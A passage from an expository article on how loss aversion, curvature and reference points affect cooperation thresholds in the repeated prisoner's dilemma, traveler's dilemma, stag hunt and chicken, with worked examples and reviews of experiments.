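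or 2/(3 + λ) in the example. It gives 0.46 at Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's λ of 1.31, and 0.40 at the mean of 1.955 that Brown and colleagues found. A loss seeker with λ = 0.5 would need a δ of at least 0.57.

The next table again uses b = 4 but changes the reference point. It also includes loss avoidance, which Kuper-Smith and Korn studied in both one-shot and iterated games.

| Reference point | Losses among T, R and P | δ*, loss aversion (λ = 2) | δ*, loss avoidance (b = 4) |
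|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | P | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | P | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 6 | R, P | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 8 | all | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Loss aversion changes δ* only when the reference point lies between P and T. If all three payoffs are gains, λ does not enter the calculation. If all three are losses, λ multiplies both the numerator and denominator of δ* and cancels. For reference points between P and T, loss aversion always lowers δ* because it increases the punishment by a larger proportion than the temptation. The effect is greatest at r = R, where the player has come to regard mutual cooperation as normal, because all of the temptation is then a gain and all of the punishment is a loss.

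Loss avoidance is less dependable. At r = 4, the penalty applies only to mutual defection, which strengthens the threat. At r = 6, mutual cooperation also brings a loss, and a player can escape the penalty, even for one round, only by exploiting the other player. The critical discount factor then jumps to 0.75.

Because the reference point matters, a change in payoffs that appears to favor cooperation can make it unsustainable. *Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (2025) examines which changes in the money payoffs are sure to preserve cooperation that players can already sustain. Any increase in P can make cooperation unsustainable, whatever happens to the other payoffs, and so can any reduction in R. Suppose P rises from 3 to 4 and R from 5 to 5.6, while T stays at 7. In raw payoffs, δ* falls from 0.50 to 0.47, so cooperation appears easier to sustain. For the loss-averse player with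 r = 4, δ* rises from 0.40 to 0.47, because mutual defection is no longer a loss. If δ is 0.45, this player could sustain cooperation before the change but not after.

Loss aversion also makes milder punishments work. Suppose that after a defection both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation. A defector gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, so the threat deters defection only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). In raw payoffs this ratio is 2/2 = 1, so one round of punishment is never enough, because there is always some chance that the game will end. With r = 4 and λ = 2 the ratio is 2/3, so one round is enough if the chance of another round is always at least two-thirds.

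All of this takes for granted that the partner is playing the same strategy. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports experiments in which cooperation did not reliably arise merely because it was an equilibrium. Nor was it enough to meet a stricter condition called risk dominance, although participants did learn to cooperate when the rewards of cooperation and the importance of the future were high enough. In the usual version of risk dominance, grim trigger must be the better choice for a player who thinks the partner equally likely to follow it or to defect in every round. That requires

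δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

The sucker's payoff S affects this threshold, though not δ*, because a doubtful player risks receiving it in the first round. With S = 2, the threshold is 0.60 in raw payoffs. At r = 4 and λ = 2 it falls only to 0.57, a much smaller drop than in δ*. At r = 2.5, where S is the only loss, it rises to 0.64 while δ* does not change. Loss aversion therefore helps cooperation more between partners who already trust each other than between strangers, and it can even stop strangers from starting to cooperate.

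### Curvature, and playing for gains or losses

When every payoff is a gain, or every payoff is a loss, only the curvature of the value function can affect δ*. The condition R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP has the same form as a choice between a sure payoff of R and a gamble that pays T with probability 1 − δ and P with probability δ. Someone who dislikes gambles will prefer the sure payoff even when the chance of P is fairly small, so δ* is lower for a risk-averse player. Snijders and Raub (1998), in *Revolution and Risk*, call this result counterintuitive. Defection resembles the gamble when both players follow grim trigger, although one might expect a cautious person to avoid cooperating because the partner could defect.

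Because diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious over gains but not over losses, it should make cooperation easier to sustain when the payoffs are gains than when they are losses. With an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses and r = 0, payoffs of 7, 5 and 3 have values of 5.54, 4.12 and 2.63, so δ* is 1.42/2.91, or about 0.49. Subtracting 8 from every payoff gives −1, −3 and −5. Their values before multiplying by λ are −1, −2.63 and −4.12. Since λ cancels, δ* is 1.63/3.12, or about 0.52.

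The difference arises because a different payoff is nearest the reference point in each game. In the game for gains, it is the punishment payoff, P, and the temptation payoff, T, is far above the reference point, where an extra unit matters less. In the game for losses, T is nearest, so defecting on a cooperator almost eliminates the loss, while the punishment only makes a large loss somewhat larger.

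Werner Raub and Chris Snijders showed in 1997 that under S-shaped utility, which is concave for gains and convex for losses, the conditions for cooperation are more restrictive when outcomes are losses than when they are gains. This contradicts the intuition that people cooperate more readily to avert a loss than to secure a gain.

The result depends on the empirical assumption that people are risk-seeking over losses. Raub and Snijders also considered players who are risk averse over both gains and losses but become less so as they get richer, and for these players the prediction reverses. Suppose that a player starts with 10 units and that utility is the logarithm of total wealth. In the game for gains, the player ends a round with 17, 15 or 13, and δ* is 0.47. In the game for losses, the player ends with 9, 7 or 5, and δ* is 0.43. Poorer players are more risk averse, so the gamble on defection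 appeals to them less.

The size of the gap between gains and losses depends on how strong the curvature is. An exponent of 0.5 would give 0.45 for gains and 0.59 for losses, a gap that an experiment might detect. An exponent of 0.88 gives a gap of about 0.03, and the estimates closest to a straight line imply an even smaller one.

Van Assen (1998), in *Effects of individual decision theory assumptions on predictions of cooperation*, pointed out that Raub and Snijders had left out games that mix gains with losses. He showed that under prospect theory these mixed games offer the best conditions for cooperation, and that the conditions improve as loss aversion increases. In the example with r = 4, λ = 2 and an exponent of 0.88, δ* is 0.35, well below its value in either the gains-only or the losses-only game. However, δ* depends heavily on which payoffs are gains and which are losses. At r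 = 6, where only T is a gain, the same parameters give 0.48, barely better than the gains-only game. With λ = 1.31, δ* is 0.52, about as bad as in the losses-only game.

Van Assen's other objection concerned probability weighting, which can also affect the conditions for cooperation. The discount factor in these games is a probability, and people may give it more or less weight than its actual value. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates for gains, people treat a probability of 0.5 as about 0.42. A player who applied that weight to each further round would not cooperate in the original game, where δ* is 0.50, but would with r = 4 and λ = 2, where δ* is 0.40. This is a simplification, since a player who instead weighted the overall chance of reaching each distant round would not discount every round by the same factor.

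### Experiments that measured people's preferences

Raub and Snijders tested their predictions in an experiment. Only a minority of participants made choices consistent with S-shaped utility. Cooperation did not generally differ between games for gains and games for losses, but risk preferences did affect how often people cooperated. Most participants lacked the preferences that the predicted difference depends on, so its absence is weak evidence against the theory of repeated games. It is better evidence against assuming that everyone has the value function of prospect theory.

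Snijders and Raub (1998) tested the link with risk aversion in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Risk-averse participants cooperated more, as the theory predicts. After controlling for risk preferences, Snijders and Raub again found no difference between gains and losses. The calculation implies this result if the two versions of the game differ only in curvature, because controlling for risk preferences removes the effect of curvature. A separate motive to avoid losses should have left some difference. They apply the result to theories of collective action, in particular the sociologist James Coleman's account of theories of revolution. It gives no reason to think that the prospect of loss in itself makes people more willing to act together.

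Risk aversion is a broad measure, though. A person might refuse a gamble because their value function is curved, because they weigh losses more heavily than gains, or because they overestimate the chance of the bad outcome. To tell these apart, a researcher has to measure utility itself. Van Assen (2008) did so with the tradeoff method in *Essays on actor perspectives in exchange networks and social dilemmas, 1999*, a dataset on utility and behaviour in prisoner's dilemmas.

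The method compares pairs of gambles. Suppose someone is indifferent between an even chance of €50 or €20 and an even chance of €62 or €10. Getting €62 instead of €50 then makes up for getting €10 instead of €20. The researcher repeats the question starting from €62, and the person now needs €76 to make up for the same sacrifice. The steps from €50 to €62 and from €62 to €76 must therefore be equal in utility. Since the second step takes more money, utility is concave over this range. The person may misjudge the even chance, but this does not distort the comparison because the misjudgement is the same in both questions.

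Van Assen and Snijders (2010), in *The effect of nonlinear utility on behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas*, elicited participants' utility and had them play several different games of indefinite length. Their theory predicted that people would cooperate more if they had more concave utility, were more risk averse or, in games with both gains and losses, were more loss averse. They found that risk aversion promoted cooperation and that loss aversion possibly did too, but they found no evidence for the effect of concave utility.

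Risk aversion can matter even when concavity does not, because it also reflects attitudes to losses and probabilities. If most people's utility is nearly linear, differences in curvature will hardly change δ*. The possible effect of loss aversion is the only evidence here that bears directly on the fall of δ* from 0.50 to 0.40. It fits the prediction that λ should matter in games with mixed payoffs. But the researchers say only that loss aversion "possibly" has an effect, so the algebra still supports the mechanism better than the experiments do.

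A newer experiment did find a difference between gains and losses. In *The emergence of cooperation in the loss domain*, Suchon (2025) found that participants cooperated more in the loss version of the game than in the gain version, whatever the payoffs, which is the opposite of what S-shaped utility implies. Participants in the loss version started with an endowment and lost part of it in each round, so that each strategy had the same expected payoff as in the gain version. The experiment varied the payoff for mutual cooperation and the expected length of the game. In some treatments cooperation could not be an equilibrium, in others it could but had rarely been observed in earlier experiments, and in the rest it was both possible and common.

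Neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity explains this well. Every payoff in the loss version was negative, so if players measured outcomes from their endowment, λ should cancel and diminishing sensitivity should have made cooperation harder. Using mutual cooperation as the reference point doesn't explain it either, since players could have done that just as easily when playing for gains. Lower final earnings may have reduced cooperation over losses in Sun and colleagues' one-shot games, but the endowment probably prevented that problem here.

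Suchon's analysis of strategies points to a more promising explanation. People playing for losses tried cooperation more often, but they punished defection more severely and were slower to cooperate again. This behaviour is closer to grim trigger, the strategy assumed in the formula for δ*. A partner who expects such a response has more to lose by defecting. The loss version may therefore have changed how people enforced cooperation, and what they expected of each other, without lowering δ*. This seems unlikely to explain the higher cooperation in the treatments where no threat is strong enough to deter defection, unless participants overestimated the threat or cared about their partner.

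People also respond to δ* only roughly. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told participants that they were playing against a computer that followed grim trigger. This removed any doubt about the partner's strategy and any reason to be kind. Yet only 1 to 3 per cent of participants behaved exactly as the theory of rational choice predicts across all their games, and 3 to 8 per cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time. With behaviour this noisy, an experiment is unlikely to detect a shift in δ* from 0.49 to 0.52. A shift from 0.50 to 0.40 should be easier to detect, especially in games whose continuation probability lies between the two values. Players who learn from experience, as simulated agents do, may never compare continued cooperation with defection.

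### When the last payoff is the reference point

In a long game, people may get used to what they receive. Shalev (1998), in *Loss Aversion in Repeated Games*, made the payoff from the previous round the reference point for the current one. A player then suffers whenever the payoff falls, even if it remains high. For a game of n rounds, a player's utility is

U = (1/n)[m × (sum of payoffs) − (1 − m)k × (sum of falls)],

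where m, between 0 and 1, is the weight on material payoffs and k is the weight on drops. A fall from 4 to 1 adds 3 to the sum of falls, while a rise adds nothing to it. (Shalev writes α for m and λ for k, but his α has nothing to do with curvature, and his λ is 0 when a player is not loss averse.)

Both weights can be converted to the usual loss-aversion coefficient, λ. In the last round, compared with no change in payoff, a payoff one unit higher than the previous one adds m to the total inside the brackets, and a payoff one unit lower subtracts m + (1 − m)k. Dividing the loss by the gain gives λ = 1 + (1 − m)k/m. When k = 1, λ = 1/m.

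Shalev's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, in which both players know in advance which round is the last. In the standard theory, they never cooperate. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nothing done in the round before can affect it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In Shalev's version, both players can cooperate in every round but the last, without threats.

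Suppose there are ten rounds and each player's strategy is to cooperate in the first nine and defect in the last, whatever the other player does. Each receives 4 nine times and then 1, for a total of 37 and a single fall of 3. A player who defects earlier receives 5 in that round and at most 1 in the last, so the falls add up to at least 4. Cooperating in the last round also brings a fall of at least 4, since the payoff is then 0. The best deviation is to defect in all ten rounds, which earns 5 nine times and then 1, for a total of 46 and a fall of 4.

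With k = 1, cooperating is at least as good as this deviation if

37m − 3(1 − m) ≥ 46m − 4(1 − m).

This simplifies to 9m ≤ 1 − m, or m ≤ 0.1. The nine extra units of payoff must not outweigh one extra unit of disappointment at the end.

A weight of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 10, so a fall must count ten times as much as an equal rise. Brown and colleagues' mean λ is about a fifth of that. Shalev cites a 1979 analysis by Fishburn and Kochenberger in which the average slope for losses was almost five times the slope for gains, which is still only about half of what the example requires. Longer games require a higher λ. With n rounds, defecting throughout earns n − 1 extra units and brings the same single unit of disappointment, so λ must be at least n.

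The requirement is so extreme because the strategies are unconditional, which lets a player defect nine times without provoking any response. If the players instead use grim trigger until the final round, early defection ends cooperation immediately and leaves the defector worse off. The only possible exception is the next-to-last round, when the partner is about to defect anyway. Defecting then adds one unit to the payoff and one unit to the final fall, so a player will cooperate if (1 − m)k ≥ m, which means λ ≥ 2 for any number of rounds. If λ is below 2, a player gains by defecting in the next-to-last round too, and cooperation unravels from the end as in the standard theory.

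The mean that Brown and colleagues found is almost exactly at this threshold, and the lower estimates are well below it. Cooperation also requires both players to reach it. With threats, the mechanism could plausibly work for two fairly loss-averse people, but it would fail for many others.

Such players would also need unusual foresight. They turn down a higher payoff in the next-to-last round because they know they would get used to it at once and suffer more when it disappeared. Someone who dislikes falls in payoff but does not anticipate getting used to a higher one would take the 5. Shalev also does not include any special pleasure that rises might bring. If they did, he notes, players with a small m would want the lowest possible payoff in the first round, so that everything afterwards felt like an improvement.

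Even when the conditions hold, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Defecting in every round remains an equilibrium, since a steady payoff of 1 involves no falls. In his analysis of infinitely repeated games, Shalev takes the extreme case of m = 0, which he does not present as realistic. Players then care only about avoiding falls, so permanent mutual defection is as good for them as permanent mutual cooperation. They punish each other by making the other player's payoffs fluctuate. For example, if a partner alternates between cooperating and defecting, a player who always defects alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1. Cooperating whenever the partner does changes these payoffs to 4 and 1, so the player would give up a unit of payoff every other round to make the fall in the next round smaller.

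## The traveler's dilemma

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player's attitude to risk is irrelevant, because defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In the traveler's dilemma, players have a similar incentive to exploit a cooperative partner, but their best action depends on what the partner does, so their attitude to risk matters even in a single round.

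The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the game in 1994 and later explained it to general readers in Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged identical antiques belonging to two travelers and does not know what they were worth. Each traveler names a price from $2 to $100 without consulting the other. If the prices match, the airline pays both travelers that amount. If they differ, it pays both the lower price, but adds a $2 reward for the traveler who named it and deducts a $2 penalty from the other. For example, if the travelers claim $46 and $100, the airline pays them $48 and $44.

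Cooperating means making a high claim, and the travelers' combined payoff is highest if both claim $100. But a traveler who expects the other to claim $100 can claim $99 and receive $101. If both reason this way, both claim $99, and each then has a reason to claim $98. The same argument applies to every claim above $2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

If the airline allowed only claims of 2 and 3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and claiming 2 would be dominant. Claiming 2 is not dominant in the full game, because the best response to a claim of 50 is 49, which pays $51, while a claim of 2 pays only $4. A high claim is risky because it pays well only if the other traveler also claims high.

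People often take this gamble when the penalty is small. Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt had students make claims of 80 to 200 cents. The equilibrium claim was 80 whatever the size of the reward and penalty, but the average claim was 180 when they were 5 cents and 120 when they were 80 cents. With repetition, claims moved towards 200 when the penalty was small and towards 80 when it was large. Game theorists also make high claims. In a 2002 experiment with the original game, 45 members of the Game Theory Society each picked a single claim to use against all the others. Only three chose the equilibrium claim of 2, and 33 chose 95 or more.

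### Playing for gains and for losses

Ispano and Schwardmann ran two experiments with students in Toulouse, using a reward and penalty of €3. In the gain version, participants received no fee and could claim from €3 to €8. In the loss version, they received €11 in cash at the start, could claim from −€8 to −€3, and had to pay back whatever they lost. Possible outcomes ranged from a loss of €11 to a loss of 10 cents, so every participant ended with less than the initial cash. Corresponding claims led to the same final earnings in both versions, unlike in the main studies by Sun and colleagues.

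In the first experiment, 34 people played for gains and 32 for losses. They played five rounds, each with a new partner, and could vary their claims in steps of 10 cents. In the second experiment, 36 people played for gains and 42 for losses. It lasted ten rounds, with steps of 50 cents, and included separate tests of risk tolerance, generosity and reasoning. One randomly chosen round or task determined each person's earnings from this part of the session.

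To compare the versions, Ispano and Schwardmann added €11 to each claim in the loss version. In the first experiment, the most common claim in the gain version was the equilibrium claim of €3, while in the loss version it was in the middle of the range. Average claims differed significantly between the versions in every round. They report a largest gap of €1.42, or 42 per cent, though the averages they give for the fifth round, €3.51 and €4.96, imply a gap of €1.45, or 41 per cent.

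The second experiment confirmed the effect, but it was smaller. Ispano and Schwardmann suggest that the larger steps may have lowered claims, because undercutting a partner meant claiming at least 50 cents less. The tasks before the game may also have changed what participants expected of each other. In the last two rounds, claims in the two versions no longer differed significantly, as both had converged towards the minimum.

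### The same gamble over gains and over losses

A simplified example based on Ispano and Schwardmann's model shows how diminishing sensitivity could produce the effect. Suppose a player in the gain version thinks that the other will claim either €3 or €6.10. The sensible options are to claim €3, which is safe, or €6, which just undercuts the higher claim. The table gives the player's payoffs in euros. The corresponding claims in the loss version are €11 lower.

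| Player's choice | Other claims low | Other claims high |
|---|---|---|
| Low claim, gains | 3 | 6 |
| High claim, gains | 0 | 9 |
| Low claim, losses | −8 | −5 |
| High claim, losses | −11 | −2 |

In both versions, the high claim costs the player €3 if the other claims low and brings an extra €3 if the other claims high. A player who cares only about the average payoff will therefore claim high if the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. For a player with a value function v, the threshold belief over gains is

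p* = [v(3) − v(0)] / [v(3) − v(0) + v(9) − v(6)].

With r = 0 and an exponent of 0.88, the difference between 0 and 3 has a value of 2.63 and the difference between 6 and 9 only 2.07, so the threshold rises to 0.56. Over losses, before multiplying by λ, the difference between −11 and −8 has a value of 2.02 and the difference between −5 and −2 a value of 2.28, so the threshold falls to 0.47. Someone who considers the two claims equally likely will therefore play safe over gains and gamble over losses.

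Loss aversion has no effect here because its coefficient, λ, cancels when every outcome is a loss, as it does in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If participants compared their final earnings with zero rather than with the €11 they had received, every outcome was a gain in both versions, and prospect theory predicts no difference between them.

However, the threshold shifts only slightly, so only players who put the chance of a high claim between 47 and 56 per cent would behave differently in the two versions. The effect could grow, because players who expect others to claim more have a stronger reason to claim more themselves. Still, curvature this slight seems unlikely to raise average claims by 42 per cent on its own.

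### Risk tolerance, mistakes or generosity

Ispano and Schwardmann concluded that people playing for losses made higher claims because they were more willing to take risks and worse at strategic reasoning, not because they were kinder to their partners.

To measure their risk tolerance, participants made ten choices between a safer lottery, paying €6 or €5, and a riskier one, paying €10.50 or €0.50. The chance of the better prize rose from 10 per cent in the first row to 100 per cent in the last. The loss version subtracted €11 from every prize. On average, participants first preferred the riskier lottery at row 6.83 over gains and row 5.95 over losses, a significant difference. A risk-neutral person is indifferent at row 5 and switches by row 6. Participants were therefore somewhat cautious over gains and close to neutral over losses, whereas prospect theory predicts that people seek risk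 over losses. Ispano and Schwardmann's explanation requires only that people are less cautious over losses than over gains.

As a second measure, participants played the traveler's dilemma against a computer that chose each claim with equal probability. They claimed an average of €4.94 over gains and €5.57 over losses. But this task also measures mistakes, because a risk-neutral or risk-averse person should always claim €3. Against this computer, that claim is the safest and earns an average of €5.73, compared with €5.09 for a claim of €5.

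The difference in reasoning was larger. On an eight-question quiz about the game, participants averaged 5.89 correct answers in the gain version and 4.21 in the loss version. The gain version paid €0.50 for each right answer, and the loss version deducted €0.50 for each wrong one. The questions also used gains or losses, so the lower scores could reflect the pressure of losing money or the difficulty of working with negative numbers.

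Participants were about equally generous with gains and losses. When they divided €8, or a loss of €8, between themselves and someone else, the average measure of giving was 3.14 for gains and 3.21 for losses. People who gave more did not make higher claims in the game.

Participants were randomly assigned to the versions, so the losses, or the way the experimenters presented them, caused the differences in claims, lottery choices and quiz scores. The evidence that risk tolerance and poor reasoning raised claims is only correlational. In the first round, each additional correct quiz answer was associated with a claim about €0.17 lower. Cautious lottery choices were also associated with lower claims, but this association fell just short of significance once the analysis included quiz scores and giving. In rounds six to ten, only quiz scores predicted claims. Multiplying the first-round associations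 by the differences between the versions gives a gap in claims of about €0.40, well below the largest gap in the first experiment. Even this may be too high, because the regressions combined the two versions without controlling for which one a person had played. If losses separately raised claims and lowered quiz scores, claims and scores would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

Ispano and Schwardmann also fitted a cognitive hierarchy model, which sorts players by how many steps ahead they think. Players at step 0 claim at random or name the maximum, and those at higher steps choose the best claim against the less sophisticated players they expect to meet. In the model, players value final earnings z as z^α, so they are risk-seeking if α is above 1. The best-fitting α was 0.95 over gains and 3.25 over losses.

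The second figure, α = 3.25, is hard to believe as a measure of risk tolerance. A person with that value would choose the riskier lottery in every row of the list, but participants in the second experiment switched to it at about row 6 on average. The estimates of sophistication help to explain the discrepancy, because they imply that between 77 and 90 per cent of people playing for losses were at step 0, depending on the round, so α describes only the remaining few. Among people playing for gains, the share at step 0 fell from 73 to 27 per cent in five rounds. A version of the model with altruism instead of risk preferences fitted the claims about equally well, so the case against altruism depends on the giving task.

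The evidence for mistakes is stronger. When Ispano and Schwardmann reduced the reward and penalty to €0.50, claims rose in both versions and were slightly higher over gains than over losses. More frequent mistakes over losses would explain this reversal, but a greater willingness to take risks over losses would not. Mistakes pull claims towards the middle of the range, which raises the average when the best claim is low and lowers it when a small penalty makes the best claim high.

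Expectations may have contributed too. In *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025), participants chose claims from 4 to 8 one after the other, and the second player did not see the first player's choice. The order affected neither the payoffs nor what players knew about each other's claims. Yet first movers claimed an average of 5.57 and second movers 6.14, and 37 per cent of first movers chose the equilibrium claim, compared with 15 per cent of second movers. If the order of moves can shift claims this much, a change from positive to negative numbers might also shift them by altering how people think about their partner.

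### Capraro's cooperative equilibrium

High claims may reflect cooperation rather than gambles or mistakes. In *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Valerio Capraro (2013) proposed that people first imagine how the game would go if they acted together, allow for the risk that the other player will deviate, and compare the result with what they would get by acting separately. Unlike a cognitive hierarchy model, this theory has no parameters to fit to the data.

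Capraro's main example allows claims from 180 to 300 with a reward and penalty of 5. Players who act separately expect 180 each. Players who act together would both claim 300, but either could claim 299 and receive 304, a gain of 4. The risk is that the other player anticipates this and claims 298, which leaves the deviator with 293, a loss of 7 compared with 300. Capraro turns this comparison into a probability of deviation:

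4 / (4 + 7) = 4/11.

If the other player keeps to 300, a cooperator also receives 300. If not, the least a cooperator can receive is 290, because the other player has no reason to claim less than 295. The forecast for acting together is therefore

(7/11) × 300 + (4/11) × 290 ≈ 296.4.

This is better than 180, so players consider only strategies that give each of them at least 296.4 on average. The equilibrium of this restricted game, which Capraro calls the cooperative equilibrium, mixes claims of 296 and 297. In an experiment by Goeree and Holt with the same payoffs, about 80 per cent of participants claimed between 290 and 300, and the average was 295. With a reward and penalty of 180, the forecast for acting together falls below 180, so the theory predicts the lowest claim, which about 80 per cent of participants made. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) also predicts high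 claims for a small penalty and low claims for a large one, but by comparing the minimum payoffs of different claims.

Capraro's formula gives a probability of deviation of 2.9/6.1, or about 0.48, for Ispano and Schwardmann's first experiment, and a forecast of €5.15. In the loss version, every payoff is €11 lower, but the gain and risk from deviating are unchanged. The forecast is therefore −€5.85, which is equivalent to €5.15 in the gain version, so the theory in this form cannot explain the main result.

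An extended version replaces average payoffs with cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 revision of prospect theory. In *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation* (2013), Capraro applies the value function twice, first to calculate the forecast and then to decide which strategies meet it. The two steps largely cancel out, and do so completely if the value function is linear. Capraro uses this linear approximation for small sums but warns that it may fail when players face large gains or losses.

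Curvature leaves a small difference between the two versions of the Toulouse game. With an exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting, the forecast is €5.03 over gains and the equivalent of €5.24 over losses. If the value function also applies to the gain and risk from deviating, the forecasts become €5.10 and €5.00, which reverses the difference. Both differences are much smaller than the €1.42 gap. Capraro's theory may explain why people make high claims, but it does little to explain why they claim more when playing for losses.

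### Do crises bring cooperation?

Ispano and Schwardmann designed their experiment to test an idea from politics and economics, that people and governments cooperate more readily to avoid losses than to secure gains. Some researchers they cite argue that the threat of losses brought about the Bretton Woods agreement on international money and Israel's cooperation with the United States during the Gulf War. Others argue that crises push governments into reform, or that threatened losses help people overcome the temptation to leave a revolt to others. There is also evidence that firms compete less fiercely on price during downturns.

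Most of these cases have other explanations. A crisis changes the actual harm from failing to cooperate, as well as how people perceive it. Rotemberg and Saloner proposed in 1986 that firms gain less from undercutting their rivals' prices when demand is low, and this mechanism doesn't require a reference point. A list of agreements reached under threat also leaves out the threats that produced no agreement.

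Larger comparisons give the idea only limited support. In *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, Mahmalat and Curran (2018) say the belief that economic crises lead to reform is among the most widely accepted in political economics, but conclude that nobody fully understands how crises would cause reform. According to *Policies in Hard Times*, a study of trade, agriculture, network industries and financial markets, crises had no significant effect on liberalisation in democracies, and autocracies reduced liberalisation after a crisis. The Inter-American Development Bank's *How Do Economic Crises Affect Reforms to Fiscal Rules in Latin America?* (2024), however, found that economic crises may encourage governments to reform their fiscal rules, though banking crises do not necessarily do so. Reform is also an imperfect measure of cooperation, since a government can sometimes impose it without its opponents'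 agreement.

The Toulouse experiment shows that losses can increase cooperation when the stakes and final earnings stay the same, which historical cases cannot establish. But its student participants were certain to lose something and could only limit the amount, whereas governments in a crisis may hope to avoid the loss altogether. That hope puts the reference point within the range of possible outcomes, where loss aversion can matter. Governments and firms can also negotiate and retaliate, which the students could not.

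If mistakes caused much of the effect in Toulouse, it should be weakest among experienced negotiators who understand their situation well. Ispano and Schwardmann expect it mainly in uncertain settings with high stakes. They suggest politicians could encourage cooperation by emphasising losses, but only in exceptional circumstances, because the effect would wear off with repeated use.

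## Stag hunt and chicken when every payoff is lowered by the same amount

In the traveler's dilemma, a high claim is risky because its payoff depends on what the other player claims, and people who played for losses made high claims more often. Being more willing to take risks does not always increase cooperation, though. Cooperating is the risky action in the stag hunt, because it brings the best outcome if the other player cooperates and the worst if they don't, but in chicken the risky action is defecting.

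### The subtract-a-constant test

Suppose an experimenter subtracts the same amount, k, from every payoff in a game. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating now earns pR + (1 − p)S − k on average and defecting earns pT + (1 − p)P − k. Both averages fall by k, so the difference between them does not change. A player who chooses the action with the highest expected utility will therefore play both versions the same way if their utility is linear in money. So will a player who chooses noisily but responds only to this difference. A player who adds a fraction of the other person's payoff to their own also has no reason to change, because the subtraction lowers the scores of both actions equally.

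Game theorists typically assume that subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change how real people play. Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2008), in *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, point out that the theory guarantees this only when the payoffs are utilities, so whether it holds for amounts of money is an empirical question. If people play the two versions differently, they are probably comparing each payoff with some fixed amount, such as zero, and the subtraction has pushed some payoffs below it.

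The subtraction also makes players poorer, which could affect the choices of a risk-averse person with no reference point. This effect is negligible for small sums. For example, a player with a total wealth of 1,000 and logarithmic utility has a threshold belief of 50.1 per cent in the game of chicken below, both before and after 7 is subtracted from every payoff. An experimenter can rule the effect out by raising the initial payment by k, as Ispano and Schwardmann did in Toulouse.

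Losses may affect play by confusing people, as they seem to have done in Toulouse, or by changing what players expect of each other, so a difference in play does not show how the reference point works. But if the value function is responsible, how play changes as the payoffs fall can help to show which part of the function matters.

### Threshold beliefs with a fixed reference point

For a player with a value function, the threshold belief depends on the values of the payoffs instead of the payoffs themselves:

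p* = [v(P) − v(S)] / {[v(P) − v(S)] + [v(R) − v(T)]}.

As before, cooperating is better above the threshold in the stag hunt and below it in chicken. In chicken both differences are negative and their signs cancel, so the threshold depends on the size of v(S) − v(P), the value lost by defecting against a defector, relative to v(T) − v(R), the value gained by defecting against a cooperator.

In chicken, the threshold is also the rate of cooperation in the equilibrium in which both players randomise, since each must cooperate just often enough to leave the other indifferent. In a large population, cooperation tends to return to this rate, because defecting gives the higher payoff when more people cooperate and cooperating does when fewer do. In the stag hunt, the threshold is a tipping point. Cooperating gives the higher payoff when enough others cooperate, so a population that starts above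 the threshold tends towards full cooperation, and one that starts below it tends towards none.

In a game of chicken with T = 6, R = 4, S = 2 and P = 0, a reference point of zero, λ = 2 and no curvature, defecting leaves a player 2 better off than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 2 worse off if the other player defects. The equilibrium rate of cooperation is therefore 2/(2 + 2), or 50 per cent. Subtracting 1 from every payoff lowers S to 1 and P to −1. Losses count double, so P is valued at −2, and defecting against a defector is now 3 worse than cooperating. The equilibrium rate rises to 3/(3 + 2), or 60 per cent.

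After subtracting 3, the payoffs are 3, 1, −1 and −3. S and P are both losses, with values of −2 and −6, so a crash is 4 worse than cooperating alone. The temptation to defect is still 2, and cooperation rises to 67 per cent. After subtracting 5, only T is a gain. A crash is still 4 worse than cooperating alone, but the temptation grows to 3 because defecting on a cooperator now turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 1. Cooperation falls to 57 per cent. Once all payoffs are losses, both differences are 4, twice their original size, and cooperation returns to 50 per cent.

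The corresponding stag hunt has R = 6, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. Its threshold depends on the same comparisons, 2 with 0 and 6 with 4, so one table gives the thresholds for both games, as percentages. Instead of loss aversion, the last two columns use a fixed penalty of b = 4 for any loss and an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, respectively.

| Amount subtracted | The four payoffs | Loss aversion (λ = 2) | Loss avoidance (b = 4) | Curvature only |
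|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1, −1 | 60 | 75 | 57 |
| 3 | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 67 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 1, −1, −3, −5 | 57 | 25 | 43 |
| 7 | −1, −3, −5, −7 | 50 | 50 | 47 |

A higher threshold makes cooperation more attractive in chicken but less attractive in the stag hunt. A hunter who thinks the other has a 55 per cent chance of cooperating would hunt the stag in the original game, but not after the experimenter subtracts 1, 3 or 5 from every payoff. Loss aversion without curvature never lowers the threshold in either game, because it makes the value function steeper below the reference point and so stretches the gap between the two lowest payoffs by at least as large a proportion as the gap between the two highest.

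The fixed penalty in loss avoidance can move the threshold either way. In the stag hunt, it discourages cooperation when only S is a loss, because defecting then guarantees a gain. It encourages cooperation when only R is a gain, because a player who defects is certain to lose. Curvature has a similar but milder effect, and Kuper-Smith and Korn warn that an exponent of about 0.7 could produce predictions much like those of loss avoidance. The most informative comparison is between a game with only gains and one where only the best payoff is a gain, because loss aversion raises the threshold from the first game to the second, while loss avoidance and curvature lower it.

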